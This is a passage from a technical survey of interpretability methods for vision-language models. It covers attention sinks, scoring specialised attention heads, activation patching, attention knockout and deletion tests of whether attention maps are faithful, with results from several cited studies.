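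If a sink has a high cosine and contributes little, the analyst can edit its key in a separate run used only to produce the map, and leave the model that writes the answer unedited. This works better than deleting the brightest tokens from the map. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the top token fell on the target in 45% of photographs with the key edit and 20% with deletion, on the same layers. The analyst should check that the answers stay nearly the same in the edited run, that removing a random direction of equal length does not clean the map, and that no new sink appears. If the sink contributes a lot, as in Gemma-4's sliding-window layers, it is better to leave it in and show the global layers separately.

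The original and cleaned maps should appear side by side, along with the layers, the thresholds and the share of attention that the edit removed. A cleaned map shows where the remaining attention went within the image, but it shouldn't be used to measure the image's total share, because the edit moves attention from the image to the text sink. Cleaned maps can still have artifacts. In the late layers of every model, the brightest token in the cleaned map fell on the outermost row or column of the image several times more often than chance would predict.

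## Identifying attention heads with a specific function

Averaging over heads works badly when only a few heads perform the function under study. Suppose three of LLaVA's 1,024 heads each put 0.3 of their attention on a bus, while the others each put none on the bus and 0.01 on the same patch of sky. In the average map, the bus gets 0.0009 and the patch of sky gets 0.01, about eleven times as much. Kang and colleagues found that, for LLaVA-1.5-7B on real photographs, the average map was sparse and noisy, but the map of head 24 in layer 14 marked the object named in the text.

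To find such a head, an analyst needs a definition of its job and a score for how well each head does it.

### Induction and retrieval heads in text models

An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If "blue bus" appeared earlier in a text and the current word is "blue", the head attends to "bus" and makes the model more likely to predict it next. To score heads for this behavior, researchers feed the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. For each token in the second copy, they take the head's attention weight on the token that followed the same token in the first copy, and they average these weights. Because the sequence is random, grammar and meaning cannot produce a high score.

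A retrieval head copies from a distant point in a long text. Researchers score it by hiding a short sentence, the "needle", in a long document and asking the model about it. A head gets a hit when the model writes a token from the needle and the head's highest attention weight is on that same token. Its score is the fraction of the needle's tokens that it hits, so six hits on a ten-token needle give a score of 0.6.

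Both scores work because the head writes the same token it attends to. An image token is not a word, so studies of VLMs have to score heads in other ways.

### Localisation heads

Kang and colleagues looked for heads that locate the object a phrase describes. They used 1,000 image-text pairs from the training set of RefCOCO, a collection of photographs with phrases that each identify one object. Their procedure has four steps.

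1. For every head outside the first two layers, add up the last text token's attention to the image and average this sum over the pairs.
2. Sort the heads by this average and keep those above the sharpest bend in the curve. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the cutoff is 0.24.
3. For each pair, mark the patches in each remaining head's map that exceed the map's mean, and join neighbouring marked patches into regions. The sizes of these regions give the spatial entropy.
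4. Record the ten heads with the lowest spatial entropy for each pair, and rank all heads by how often they are among the ten.

With $|C_i|$ as the number of patches in region $i$, the spatial entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i P(C_i)\log P(C_i), \qquad P(C_i) = \frac{|C_i|}{\sum_m |C_m|}.$$

A map with a single region has an entropy of 0. A map with regions of 20, 5 and 5 patches has an entropy of 0.87.

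Neither criterion uses the object's location. A head that always highlighted the same background patch would also have an entropy of 0, and a visual sink can produce such a map. If one patch takes half of a head's image attention, the other patches average only about half the mean, so few of them pass the threshold. Gandikota and Bau (2026) reimplemented the method in *Gaze Heads* and note that the method's code also drops heads whose attention concentrates on the bottom row of the image.

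A separate check against labelled objects gives evidence that the selected heads follow the text. Among heads that were in the top ten for at least 1% of pairs, the attention of higher-ranked heads tended to overlap more with the correct object, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model.

To locate an object in a new photograph, Kang and colleagues smooth the maps of the three top-ranked heads, add them up, keep the values above the mean and draw a box around the largest region. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the labelled box is at least half the area the two cover together.

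| Model | RefCOCO validation | RefCOCOg validation (longer phrases) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 73.2% | 65.2% |
| Mini-Gemini-2B | 74.0% | 65.1% |
| InternVL-6B | 85.2% | 81.1% |
| Yi-VL-6B | 85.1% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 85.3% | 81.1% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 86.1% | 82.4% |
| LLaVA-7B | 80.3% | 77.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.5% | 82.3% |
| LLaVA-13B | 82.8% | 79.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 87.2% | 84.3% |

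On RefCOCO, the best earlier method without training reached 65.0%, and Shikra-7B, a VLM trained to output boxes, reached 87.0%.

About three heads worked best. In a related test that scores the exact outline of the object, the average over the ten models was 64.5 with one head, 67.1 with three, 66.6 with four and 58.9 with five. The paper gives the four-head average as 65.4, but its ten individual scores average 66.6. Kang and colleagues compared the numbers of heads on one of the sets they also report results for, but this hardly matters because the scores for two to four heads are so close.

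Using the same heads for every photograph matters much more. When Kang and colleagues instead picked the three best heads separately for each photograph, using the same two criteria, LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy fell from 87.2% to 67.4%. In a single photograph, a compact region of high attention is often on the wrong thing.

The maps show what information the heads carry, which can differ from what the model can put into words. LLaVA-1.5-7B located only 2.9% of RefCOCOg objects when it wrote the coordinates itself, compared with 82.3% using the maps. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that localisation heads may give only indirect support when the model generates text normally. They also call the heads an innate property of VLMs, but suggest that training on box coordinates may have taught the models where objects are.

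### Visual heads

Bi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*, searched for heads that attend to the image in general. They compared nine LLaVA variants, built on four families of language models, using 5,700 counting questions with single-digit answers. For each head, they averaged the total attention from the answer position to the image. This attention was high in the first layers, lower after that, higher again in intermediate layers, and low near the end except in a few heads.

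On two other benchmarks, distinctive patterns appeared mainly in the first few layers. Bi and colleagues therefore added a concentration score $C$, which is 1 minus the normalised entropy of the head's attention. (They print a plain logarithm in the entropy and a base-2 logarithm in its maximum. If the plain one is natural, even attention scores 0.31 instead of 0, although the order of the heads stays the same.) The final score for a head in layer $l$ is

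$$\text{Score} = \sum_{j \in \text{image}} a_j\,\big(1 + C\, f(l)\big), \qquad f(l) = \frac{k}{l + \epsilon} + a\,e^{-bl},$$

with constants $k$, $a$, $b$ and a small $\epsilon$. The function $f$ shrinks with depth, so the score favours early layers by design. With all three constants set to 1, for example, a head that puts half its attention on the image with a concentration of 0.5 scores 0.84 in layer 1 and 0.51 in layer 20. Early layers already have an advantage, since their high image shares may only reflect the number of image tokens.

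Bi and colleagues also removed heads from LLaVA-1.5-7B and tested it on MMBench, a general test of VLMs. Removing the 20 top-scoring heads from the first third of the network lowered accuracy by 24 points, while removing 20 random heads there lowered it by 3. In the last third, the losses were 7 points and 1 point. The direction of these differences is probably right, but the exact numbers are doubtful. The paper gives the model's accuracy before any removal as 77.6% in one table and 75.4% in another, and several of the losses are identical under different conditions. Removing early heads can also impair how the model processes the question, which a test on text-only questions would reveal.

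Models from the same family had nearly the same visual heads, with correlations above 0.8 between their scores. Between families, the correlation was below 0.1. Bi and colleagues attribute the low correlation to differences in pretraining, but the arbitrary numbering of heads within a layer would produce much of it anyway. Swapping heads 5 and 9, along with their parts of the output matrix, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Two models trained separately could therefore have the same number of visual heads, with the same function, and still show no correlation when compared head by head. Variants built on the same language model inherit its numbering, so their high correlation suggests that further training mostly keeps these heads in place.

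### Patching with pairs of images

Activation patching tests whether a head affects the answer by copying part of the model's internal state from one run into another. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, developed a version for images called NOTICE. It uses two photographs that differ in one respect, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass, and a question that offers both answers. The model first processes the puppy photograph (the clean run) and then the goat photograph (the corrupted run). The researchers repeat the corrupted run with one component's output replaced by its output from the clean run, and calculate

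$$\text{restoration} = P_{\text{patched}}(\text{"puppy"}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{"puppy"}).$$

If the probability of "puppy" is 0.10 with the goat photograph and 0.35 after patching one head, that head restores 0.25.

Earlier work had corrupted images by adding random noise to their vectors, which gives the model an input unlike anything in its training. In BLIP, an older VLM with cross-attention, only the last feed-forward layer seemed to matter when noise was used, but the middle layers stood out with image pairs, as they had in studies of text models. Pairs made by editing part of a photograph with an image generator gave similar results to pairs from existing datasets. The method still depends on the quality of the pairs, because two real photographs usually differ in their backgrounds as well as in the intended way.

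Golovanevsky and colleagues found heads in both BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B that had large effects across all the tasks they tested. In BLIP, they describe some of these cross-attention heads as detecting objects and others as suppressing objects or outliers. In LLaVA, the important heads only suppressed outliers, and they conclude that LLaVA's self-attention heads do not ground language in the image.

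Different selection methods may explain the apparent contradiction with Kang and colleagues, who found heads that locate objects well in the same LLaVA model. They chose heads by their attention maps, while Golovanevsky and colleagues chose them by their effect on the model's answer to a two-option question. Heads that duplicate each other's information would have small individual effects, so NOTICE provides good evidence about the heads with the largest effects but does not show that LLaVA lacks heads that locate objects.

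### Gaze heads

Gandikota and Bau looked for heads whose attention moves when the question moves. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B comic strips of six panels and asked what was happening in each panel in turn. If $A_{k,j}$ is a head's attention from the last prompt token to panel $j$ when the question is about panel $k$, averaged over 500 strips, the gaze score is

$$\text{gaze score} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}.$$

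A head that always puts 0.5 of its attention on the panel in question scores 0.5, while one that always puts 0.5 on the first panel scores only 0.08. But the score also increases with total attention to the image. A head that spreads 0.9 evenly over the panels scores 0.15, more than the 0.1 scored by a head that always puts 0.1 on the panel in question and none on the others.

The highest-scoring heads were mostly in layers 20 to 28 of 36. When the model described a whole strip, the attention of the top 100 heads moved from panel to panel along with the text, and in the opposite direction when the prompt asked for reverse order.

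To test whether these heads control the description, Gandikota and Bau changed their attention scores before the softmax, adding a large number for one panel's tokens and subtracting it for the others. They then asked the model about the strip's main event, and a second language model judged which panel the answer described. Across 3,000 combinations of strip and panel, the answer matched the chosen panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing. Making the same change to random heads from layers 20 to 35 gave 14.6%.

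Accuracy ranged from 64.7% to 83.1% across five wordings of the question. The size of the gap also depends on the choice of control heads, which reached 38.6% when they were drawn from the half of all heads with the lowest gaze scores. Because all tokens share one softmax, adding a large number to one panel's scores also draws attention away from the text. This helps explain why the same change to all 1,152 heads destroyed the output.

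The edit also worked partway through an answer and on ordinary photographs. When the target panel changed every 50 tokens, the order in which the model described the panels had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the schedule, or 0.59 according to a judge that was not given the schedule. On COCO photographs, the model named the object in the chosen region 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% for random heads.

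The table gives the best result for each model and the number of heads that produced it.

| Model | Heads redirected | Gaze heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 10 | 68.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75 | 72.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100 | 83.1% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 500 | 70.2% | 12.0% |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 100 | 68.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90 | 66.2% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 140 | 62.7% | 31.0% |
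| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 160 | 39.0% | 13.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 100 | 35.3% | 26.7% |
| Bunny-3B | 10 | 8.3% | 0.0% |

Some controls score far below the guessing rate because the researchers counted an answer as a miss if the edit barely changed it.

Gandikota and Bau suggest that gaze heads form only if developers train the vision encoder together with the language model, and they list both LLaVA models and Bunny as having frozen encoders. But Bi and colleagues list LLaVA-NeXT (also called LLaVA-1.6) as fully trainable. Resolution is another possible cause. If LLaVA-1.5 pads a strip of six square panels to its square input, each panel gets only about 16 of the 576 image tokens.

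Gaze heads and localisation heads are mostly different. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the two methods shared one of their top 10 heads and 26 of their top 100, compared with about 9 of the top 100 expected by chance. Redirecting the top 100 localisation heads moved the answer to the chosen panel 60.2% of the time. This is not quite a fair test of Kang and colleagues' method, because it needs only three heads and gets worse with five.

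Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, chose heads by their effect instead of their attention. Their images were strips of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, with questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" For each head, they copied the query from a run whose answer was in a different panel. If the model then gave the letter from that other panel of its own image, the query must have carried the location. Copying the queries of the 32 chosen heads had this effect in 74.0% of cases, compared with 64.2% for the top 100 heads by gaze score and none for random heads. Of the 32, 23 were also in that top 100. The comparison favors the 32 heads because the researchers selected them on the same kind of question.

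The 32 heads could redirect the answer, but the model could often answer correctly without them. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked these heads' attention to the image, 88.2% of answers stayed correct, because tokens between the shape word and the answer also contained information about the letter. When they blocked both routes, only 2.6% of answers stayed correct.

### Attention when an answer switches between image and text

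Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, tracked attention as models generated answers that need the image for one part and the text for another. Their main task pairs a photograph of a fruit with an unrelated arithmetic puzzle. The model must use a fixed sentence format to name the fruit and then give the answer to the puzzle. They tested two sizes each of LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL.

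At each step, they sum the attention to each part of the input (image, puzzle, instruction and the answer so far), average it over all heads and layers, and subtract that part's mean over all steps and examples. The subtraction removes constant effects such as the text sink, which drew about 30% of the attention in one model. A value of zero therefore means that a part received its average amount of attention, not that it received none.

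Attention to the image peaked at the name of the fruit, and attention to the puzzle peaked at the number. Attention to the instruction rose at the start of the answer and again between its two parts. When the instruction called for the number first, the peaks came in the opposite order. The image peak then came late in the answer, so the usual decline in image attention over an answer depends partly on what the model is writing.

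Averaging over heads does little harm here because the question is how much attention a whole group of tokens gets at one step compared with another. But the averages cannot show which heads changed their attention, or where in the image they attended. A peak in attention to the image can also reflect the word just written as well as the one coming next, since attention stayed high for one step after the fruit's name, when "strawberry" had become the model's latest input.

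Blocking the image supports the first pattern. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, blocking it while the model named the fruit lowered accuracy from 65% to 15%, and many of the remaining answers were guesses such as "banana". Blocking it during the words "The fruit in the image is" did not lower accuracy. Blocking the instruction between the two parts reduced the share of responses that answered the puzzle from 84% to 0.2%. But the model solved only 4% of the puzzles even without blocking, so this task can't show whether attention to the puzzle helps the model solve it.

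In another task, a caption contradicts the photograph about how two objects are placed, and the model must state both versions. LLaVA-OneVision-7B attended mostly to the text while stating each version and got both right in 21.3% of cases. Increasing attention to the image at the first word of the image's relation, and to the caption at the first word of the caption's relation, raised this to 49.8%. Increasing attention to the image throughout lowered it to 8.6%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose attention already peaked in the right places, improved by only 2.7 points.

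### Choosing the best of a thousand heads

Among about a thousand heads, some will look specialised by luck. Suppose an analyst tests 1,024 heads on 20 photographs, and the patch each head attends to most has a 10% chance of falling on the object. For an average head, this happens twice. If the heads are independent, there is a 91% chance that it happens seven times or more for at least one of them, which would then look like a localisation head with at least 35% accuracy. With 500 photographs, the luckiest head would reach only about 14%. Using more photographs reduces the problem, and testing the chosen head on new ones shows whether its accuracy was luck.

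Gandikota and colleagues ranked the heads on 200 pairs of runs, decided how many to use on another 100, and computed their results on a further 500. Gandikota and Bau also selected their heads on separate comics, but they chose the number of heads that gave the highest accuracy on the test strips. In Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy was 63.2% with 50 heads, 83.1% with 100 and 75.6% with 150. Choosing the number this way may have inflated the highest accuracy by a few points, but this could not account for the difference between the selected heads and the random heads.

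### Naming a head

Giving a head a name such as "object detector" implies that it does the same thing on new inputs, and a few pictures are weak evidence for that. At the 10% hit rate above, about one head in 1,024 would hit the object in all three of three photographs by chance. Asking about different objects in the same photograph distinguishes a head that attends to the object in the question from one that always attends to the most prominent object.

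A head's name should also be no broader than the test used to find it. The heads that Gandikota and colleagues found by asking for letters overlapped only partly with those they found by asking for shapes or drawn objects, so "letter-reading heads" would be a safer name for the first set. Bi and colleagues found that head 12 in layer 30 attended more to the image when the question named an object than when it did not. An analyst who used only one type of question could have missed this head or described it too broadly.

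### Text heads on image tokens

The studies of localisation, visual and gaze heads search for heads within the VLM instead of starting from heads with a known function in text. They therefore do not test whether an induction or retrieval head in the backbone does the same job on image tokens after multimodal training.

The indirect evidence is mixed on whether visual heads and retrieval heads are the same. Gupta and colleagues found that text-only language models also shift attention between two passages as they move from one task to the next, so this behaviour does not depend on images. Gandikota and colleagues found that the heads that match a requested shape to its panel also match a requested colour, and that largely the same heads link a letter the model has just written to the panel it came from. Some heads can therefore apply one operation to different content. However, Bi and colleagues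 report that visual heads cluster in certain layers while retrieval heads are spread across the network, which suggests that they are different heads.

An analyst could test whether a head's function carries over from text to image tokens by writing out a picture strip as text ("panel 1: star, T; panel 2: heart, E") and asking the same question about both versions. The function has not carried over if copying the head's query between runs redirects the answer for the text but not for the picture.

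## Testing whether an attention map is faithful

A map is faithful if the output depended on the regions it marks, so a test has to change something and measure the effect on the output. An analyst can block attention between chosen tokens to test whether the model needs a particular route for image information, or hide part of the image to test whether the model needs that part. Both tests need a control, because almost any disturbance has some effect.

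### Attention knockout

In attention knockout, the analyst chooses a set $T$ of query tokens, such as the question, a set $S$ of key tokens, such as the image, and some layers. In every head of those layers, the mask becomes

$$M_{ij} = -\infty \quad \text{for } i \in T,\; j \in S,$$

which makes the attention weights from $T$ to $S$ exactly zero. The analyst then runs the model again and compares the probability of the original answer before ($p_1$) and after ($p_2$):

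$$\text{relative change} = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{p_1} \times 100\%$$

If the probability of "red" falls from 0.90 to 0.36, the relative change is −60%, but "red" may still be the most likely word, in which case counting only changed answers would miss the drop. *From Vision to Language* (2026) applies knockout to a choice between a correct caption and a foil (a caption with one element altered). This ties the effect to a specific piece of visual information.

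Knockout also increases the attention weights it doesn't block. If the blocked tokens received a share $A$ of a query's attention, softmax multiplies all the other weights by $1/(1-A)$. Wu and colleagues found that the image receives 82.5% of the attention to the prompt in the first two layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, so blocking the image there would make the weights on the text almost six times as large. Some of the damage from an early knockout may therefore come from distorted attention to the text. To check this, an analyst can leave the attention open and replace the image tokens' keys and values in those layers with those from a blank image.

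### The route from image to answer

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used knockout to trace how image information reaches the answer. They took six types of question from GQA, with about 920 of each on average. They analysed only questions the model answered correctly, such as "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" They blocked attention in about nine neighbouring layers at a time and moved this window through the network. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers.

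| Blocked attention | Centre of the window | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Question to image | Layers 0 to 4 | About −60% on average |
| Question to image | Around layer 10 | About −21% on average for four question types, less for the other two |
| Last token to question | Middle layers | Up to about −30%, for choices between two attributes |
| Last token to image | Any layer | Almost none, except a slight drop for open questions about attributes |
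| Last token to itself | Any layer | Almost none |

Most of the image information thus passes first to the question tokens and then, in the middle layers, to the last token. Applying the model's output layer to the last token's vector shows the correct answer's probability rising from near zero to between 20% and 70% at about the same depth.

Zhang and colleagues then blocked the patches containing the objects in the question separately from the rest of the image. Blocking the rest caused most of the early drop, while blocking the object patches caused most of the drop around layer 10. They conclude that the question tokens first receive general information about the image and later the relevant details. The early drop may partly reflect the number of tokens blocked, since the rest of the image usually has many more patches than the objects do. The evidence for the later stage is better because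 the smaller set had the larger effect there. The layer numbers are approximate, since a nine-layer window centred on layer 10 covers layers 6 to 14.

Anyone reimplementing the method should use the mask given above. The formula in the paper swaps the query and key positions, so it would block attention from the image to the question, which the causal mask already blocks. The large effects suggest that the code has the positions in the right order.

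A nine-layer window leaves 31 of the 40 layers open, so the last token could still have attended directly to the image in those layers. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) rules this out for another model, Qwen3-VL-4B, by blocking the direct route in all layers at once, which had almost no effect on accuracy. Blocking the text tokens' attention to the image lowered accuracy the most, by 10.5 points on a task about relations. The paper leaves open whether the model switches to the direct route when the text tokens are blocked, which might have kept this loss small.

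In both models, the answer depended little on the last token's attention to the image, which is what many heat maps show. Such a map can still mark the right object, but it is poor evidence of how the information reached the answer.

A model may use a route it doesn't need. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked their 32 gaze heads from attending to the image, most answers stayed the same because a second route also carried the information. They also blocked all attention to the image except from any head at the word for the shape and from the 32 gaze heads at the last token, and concluded that the model needs to read the image at only a few tokens. Blocking everything except one route tests whether that route is sufficient, which ordinary knockout cannot do.

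### Deleting a region of the image

A deletion test works on the photograph itself and can compare maps from any method. The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect questions that the model answers correctly with the whole photograph.
2. Divide the photograph into a grid and find the cells with the highest values on the map.
3. Cover those cells and ask the question again.
4. Cover a random region of the same size and compare how often the answer changes.

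*AnswerMap* divides each image into an 8 by 8 grid and greys out the 8 highest-ranked cells, or 12.5% of the image. The main results are for Qwen3-VL-4B on 400 questions from TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, and 800 from GQA. The paper builds its own maps from the model's yes-or-no answers about strips of the image, and the occlusion maps by hiding one cell at a time.

| Source of the deleted region | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
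|---|---|---|
| *AnswerMap* | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient-weighted relevancy | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Token Activation Map | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Attention, "best" layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| Attention rollout | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random cells | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Random cells outside all the maps' regions | 3.3% | 2.7% |

On TextVQA, deleting the region highlighted by the best layer's attention changed more than twice as many answers as deleting random cells, so the attention map contained some information about which parts of the image mattered. On GQA, deleting the highlighted region did no better than deleting random cells. *AnswerMap*'s lead over occlusion is much less certain than its lead over attention. With 400 questions, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about five points, and on the three other models tested, the two methods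 were within a point of each other. But *AnswerMap* needs only 16 runs of the model per map, compared with 65 for occlusion.

The attention baseline is weaker than one an analyst could build, partly because it keeps the attention sinks. *AnswerMap* itself attributes attention's poor results to these sinks. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* found about five visual sinks per image in the same model, Qwen3-VL-4B, though on different photographs. If the sinks are strong in the chosen layer and fall in separate cells, they could take up five of the eight deleted cells.

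The baseline has one map per layer, so it must combine the heads, presumably by averaging, though the paper does not specify how. Averaging would hide a few heads that locate the object well. *AnswerMap* also tried choosing localisation heads separately for each photograph, and deleting their regions did no better than deleting random regions. This is not a fair test of Kang and colleagues' method, which chooses the same heads for all photographs and loses much of its accuracy without that step.

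*AnswerMap* chose its "best" layer by comparing each layer's map with the point the model gave when asked to locate an object. The chosen layer, 15 of 36, had a correlation of 0.22 with the coordinates of those points, against −0.04 for the last layer. But the last layer did better on the two scores in the paper's main comparison, and the chosen layer is not the best for deletion either, since the two are about equal there. The 18.8% is therefore a fair result for a simple single-layer map, but not an upper limit for attention.

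### Choosing the control region

The two random controls in the table have opposite biases. If the 8 random cells are drawn uniformly from the whole grid, there is a 68% chance that at least one is also among a given map's 8 cells. The control then deletes part of the region under test, which makes the map look less useful. Drawing only from cells that no method selected avoids this overlap, but it also excludes the cells most likely to matter, which makes every map look better. Reporting both controls, as *AnswerMap* does, gives a range for each map's usefulness.

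A control region should also have a similar shape and position. A compact block can cover a whole word, while eight scattered cells may leave every word readable. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) tested four VLMs on 1,800 image-question pairs and found that their attention falls disproportionately along the border of the image. Border cells make up 28 of the 64 cells in an 8 by 8 grid, and photographers rarely put the subject there. An attention map may do worse than random cells only because it marks the border more often. Control cells at the same distance from the edge would show whether the map contains anything beyond this preference.

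Position also matters for text tokens. *VAttnPO* (2026) ranked tokens by their attention to an important image region, then masked equal-sized sets of high-ranked, low-ranked, random and position-matched tokens. Tokens with different ranks still had different effects after matching for average position, so position alone did not explain the result.

The size of the deleted area also affects the result. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, masked the top 30% of patches in three families of VLMs and lost 8.2 to 11.3 points of accuracy. Judging how much of such a loss is due to the map requires comparing it with the loss from masking a random 30%. The model may also react to the covering itself, such as a grey square. Repeating the test with blur is a simple way to check for this, and in *AnswerMap* it changed the result from 53.4% to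 54.0%.

### When two regions carry the same information

A deletion test can miss a region that the model used. Suppose a photograph contains two signs with the same street name, and the model is asked what the street is called. If the model can read either sign, hiding just one doesn't change its answer, so the test would find neither sign important even though the answer came from them.

Showing the model a region alone avoids this problem but can understate the importance of regions that are only useful together. If the question is whether the bus is taller than the van, neither vehicle is enough by itself. The table gives hypothetical probabilities of the right answer for both cases.

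| Question | Neither region visible | Only A | Only B | Both | Effect of hiding A | Effect of showing only A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street name on two signs | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Heights of two vehicles | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0 |

Deleting a region tests whether it is necessary given everything else in the picture, and showing the region alone tests whether it is sufficient. If either test finds a clearly larger effect than its control, the region can affect the answer. If the deletion test finds no effect but the other test does, the region may still have been one of several sources that were each sufficient.

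Testing every pair of cells in an 8 by 8 grid would take 2,016 runs. It takes fewer runs to delete cells in order of their weight in the map, highest first, until the answer changes, as Serrano and Smith did with the inputs to an attention layer, and then compare the number of deletions with the number needed in a random order. If the map marks both signs, this method deletes both early.

Redundancy can also arise inside the model. The vision encoder mixes information between patches, so image tokens next to the sign may contain some of its content. Covering the sign in the photograph removes that content from all the tokens, whereas blocking attention to the sign's own tokens leaves it in the neighbouring ones. The same region can therefore seem important in a deletion test and unimportant in a knockout.

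Averages over many questions hide such cases. According to *AnswerMap*'s summary, Song, Wang and colleagues found in *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous* (2026) that the faithfulness of attention varies from input to input, and that often no attended region is individually necessary. A change rate of 18.8% could therefore combine questions where the attended region was essential, questions where the model had another source, and questions where the map was wrong. Running both a deletion test and a sufficiency test on each question would help separate these groups.

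### Showing a region alone

*AnswerMap* builds its maps from a sufficiency test, since the model sees each of the eight horizontal and eight vertical strips on its own. With $p_i^{\text{row}}$ and $p_j^{\text{col}}$ as the probabilities of "yes" for row $i$ and column $j$, the value of a cell is

$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\, p_j^{\text{col}}.$$

If the model assigns a 90% probability to the bus being in row 5 and an 80% probability to it being in column 3, the cell where they cross gets 0.72. The method doesn't record which rows go with which columns, so if two buses are in different rows and columns, the two empty cells where one bus's row crosses the other's column also get high scores.

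The strips show where the model can recognise something, but it may have relied on something else when it answered the original question with the whole photograph, so the map still needs the deletion test.

Another version of the test keeps the whole photograph and adds a close-up of the region the map marks. On 500 TextVQA questions, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 91.6% correctly without a close-up, 92.4% with the map's close-up, and 89.0% with a random close-up. The map's close-up therefore produced a net gain of four correct answers over no close-up. *AnswerMap* emphasises that the map's close-up corrected half of the model's 42 wrong answers, but a random close-up corrected 38% of them, so much of this effect did not depend on the map.

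### Blank and swapped images

A deletion test makes little sense for questions the model can answer without the image. According to The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw*, a Stanford University study found that four leading models from 2025 kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six image benchmarks when they received no image. On medical benchmarks, this figure reached 99%. The analyst can identify these questions by replacing each image with a blank one of the same size, then report them separately.

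In its deletion test on TextVQA, *AnswerMap* separated the questions whose answers changed when the whole image was removed from those whose answers stayed the same. Deleting the marked region changed 57.4% of answers in the first group and 22.0% in the second, where deleting random regions changed 2.4%. In that 22.0%, the model answered correctly without any image but gave a different answer when only the marked region was missing. The region influenced the answer, but the model did not need it to answer correctly. The rest of the photograph may have misled the model once the relevant text was gone.

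A region can also support a wrong answer. On POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a named object is in a photograph, Qwen3-VL-4B sometimes answered yes when the object was absent. Deleting the region that *AnswerMap* marked reversed 69.5% of these false claims, while deleting a random region reversed 11.2%. For correct claims, the figures were 41.0% and 1.4%. A region can therefore pass a deletion test without containing the object.

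To test whether a map depends on the picture, the analyst can swap in a different photograph, keep the same question and check whether the bright areas move. A map that stays the same mostly reflects positions, sinks or the wording of the question. With swapped photographs, *AnswerMap*'s maps no longer matched the points the model had given for the original photographs. The AUC, the probability that a map ranks the cell with the point above a random cell, fell from 0.824 to 0.475, where 0.5 is chance. With a blank photograph it was exactly 0.5, but this was inevitable because all the strips in each direction were identical. A blank image is a more useful check for attention maps, since sinks and position effects can still produce a pattern there.

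### A trained grounder that passes the deletion test

Attention in a module trained to find relevant regions can do far better on a deletion test. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026) adds such a module, called a visual grounder, to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. At each reasoning step, the model writes down what to check in the image, and the grounder uses cross-attention to collect the image features for that step and insert them into the text as 32 extra vectors. Training rewarded correct answers, and gave them a small bonus when the grounder's attention resembled a map from a separate vision-language model.

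On V\*, the benchmark of small details in large photographs, the system answered 83.8% of questions correctly. Masking the regions with the most grounder attention lowered accuracy by 47.3 points, to 36.5%, while masking the same number of random regions lowered it by 6.1 points, to 77.7%. Guessing would give an accuracy close to 36.5%, because most questions have four options and the rest have two.

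This is strong evidence that the grounder's attention marks regions the answer depends on. Part of the contrast comes from the benchmark, because the objects in V\* questions are tiny. Random masks usually miss them, and covering them makes the question unanswerable for any model. A map from a good object detector would probably pass the same test.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the answer depended on the grounder, because the language model also receives the ordinary image tokens. Masking the photograph removes the object from both those tokens and the grounder's input. A researcher could separate the two effects by masking the regions only in the grounder's input.

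### Overlap with labelled regions

If a photograph comes with a box around the relevant object, an analyst can measure how much of the attention map falls inside it. Some overlap may be accidental, because a map that is always concentrated at the centre will overlap with many objects. As a control, the analyst can repeat the measurement with a box of the same size and shape elsewhere in the image. Placing this box far from the object tests whether the map is more concentrated on the object than on unrelated parts of the image. Overlap alone measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the test doesn't change the model or its input.

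Even as a measure of plausibility, overlap can disagree with expert judgement. The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see* describes a study of four VLMs on chest X-rays by a team in Hyderabad. MAIRA-2's heat maps overlapped more than MedGemma's with the regions radiologists had marked, but two radiologists who examined the maps rated MedGemma higher. The researchers suggest that a broader map may be more useful because a radiologist also examines the area around an abnormality.

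### The chest X-ray audit

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, combined an overlap measure with an occlusion test on chest X-rays. Their main model was MedGemma-4B, in its original form and after two kinds of fine-tuning, one limited to five layers and one covering all 34. For the attention map, they averaged the last text token's attention to the 256 image tokens over all heads in layers 10 to 20.

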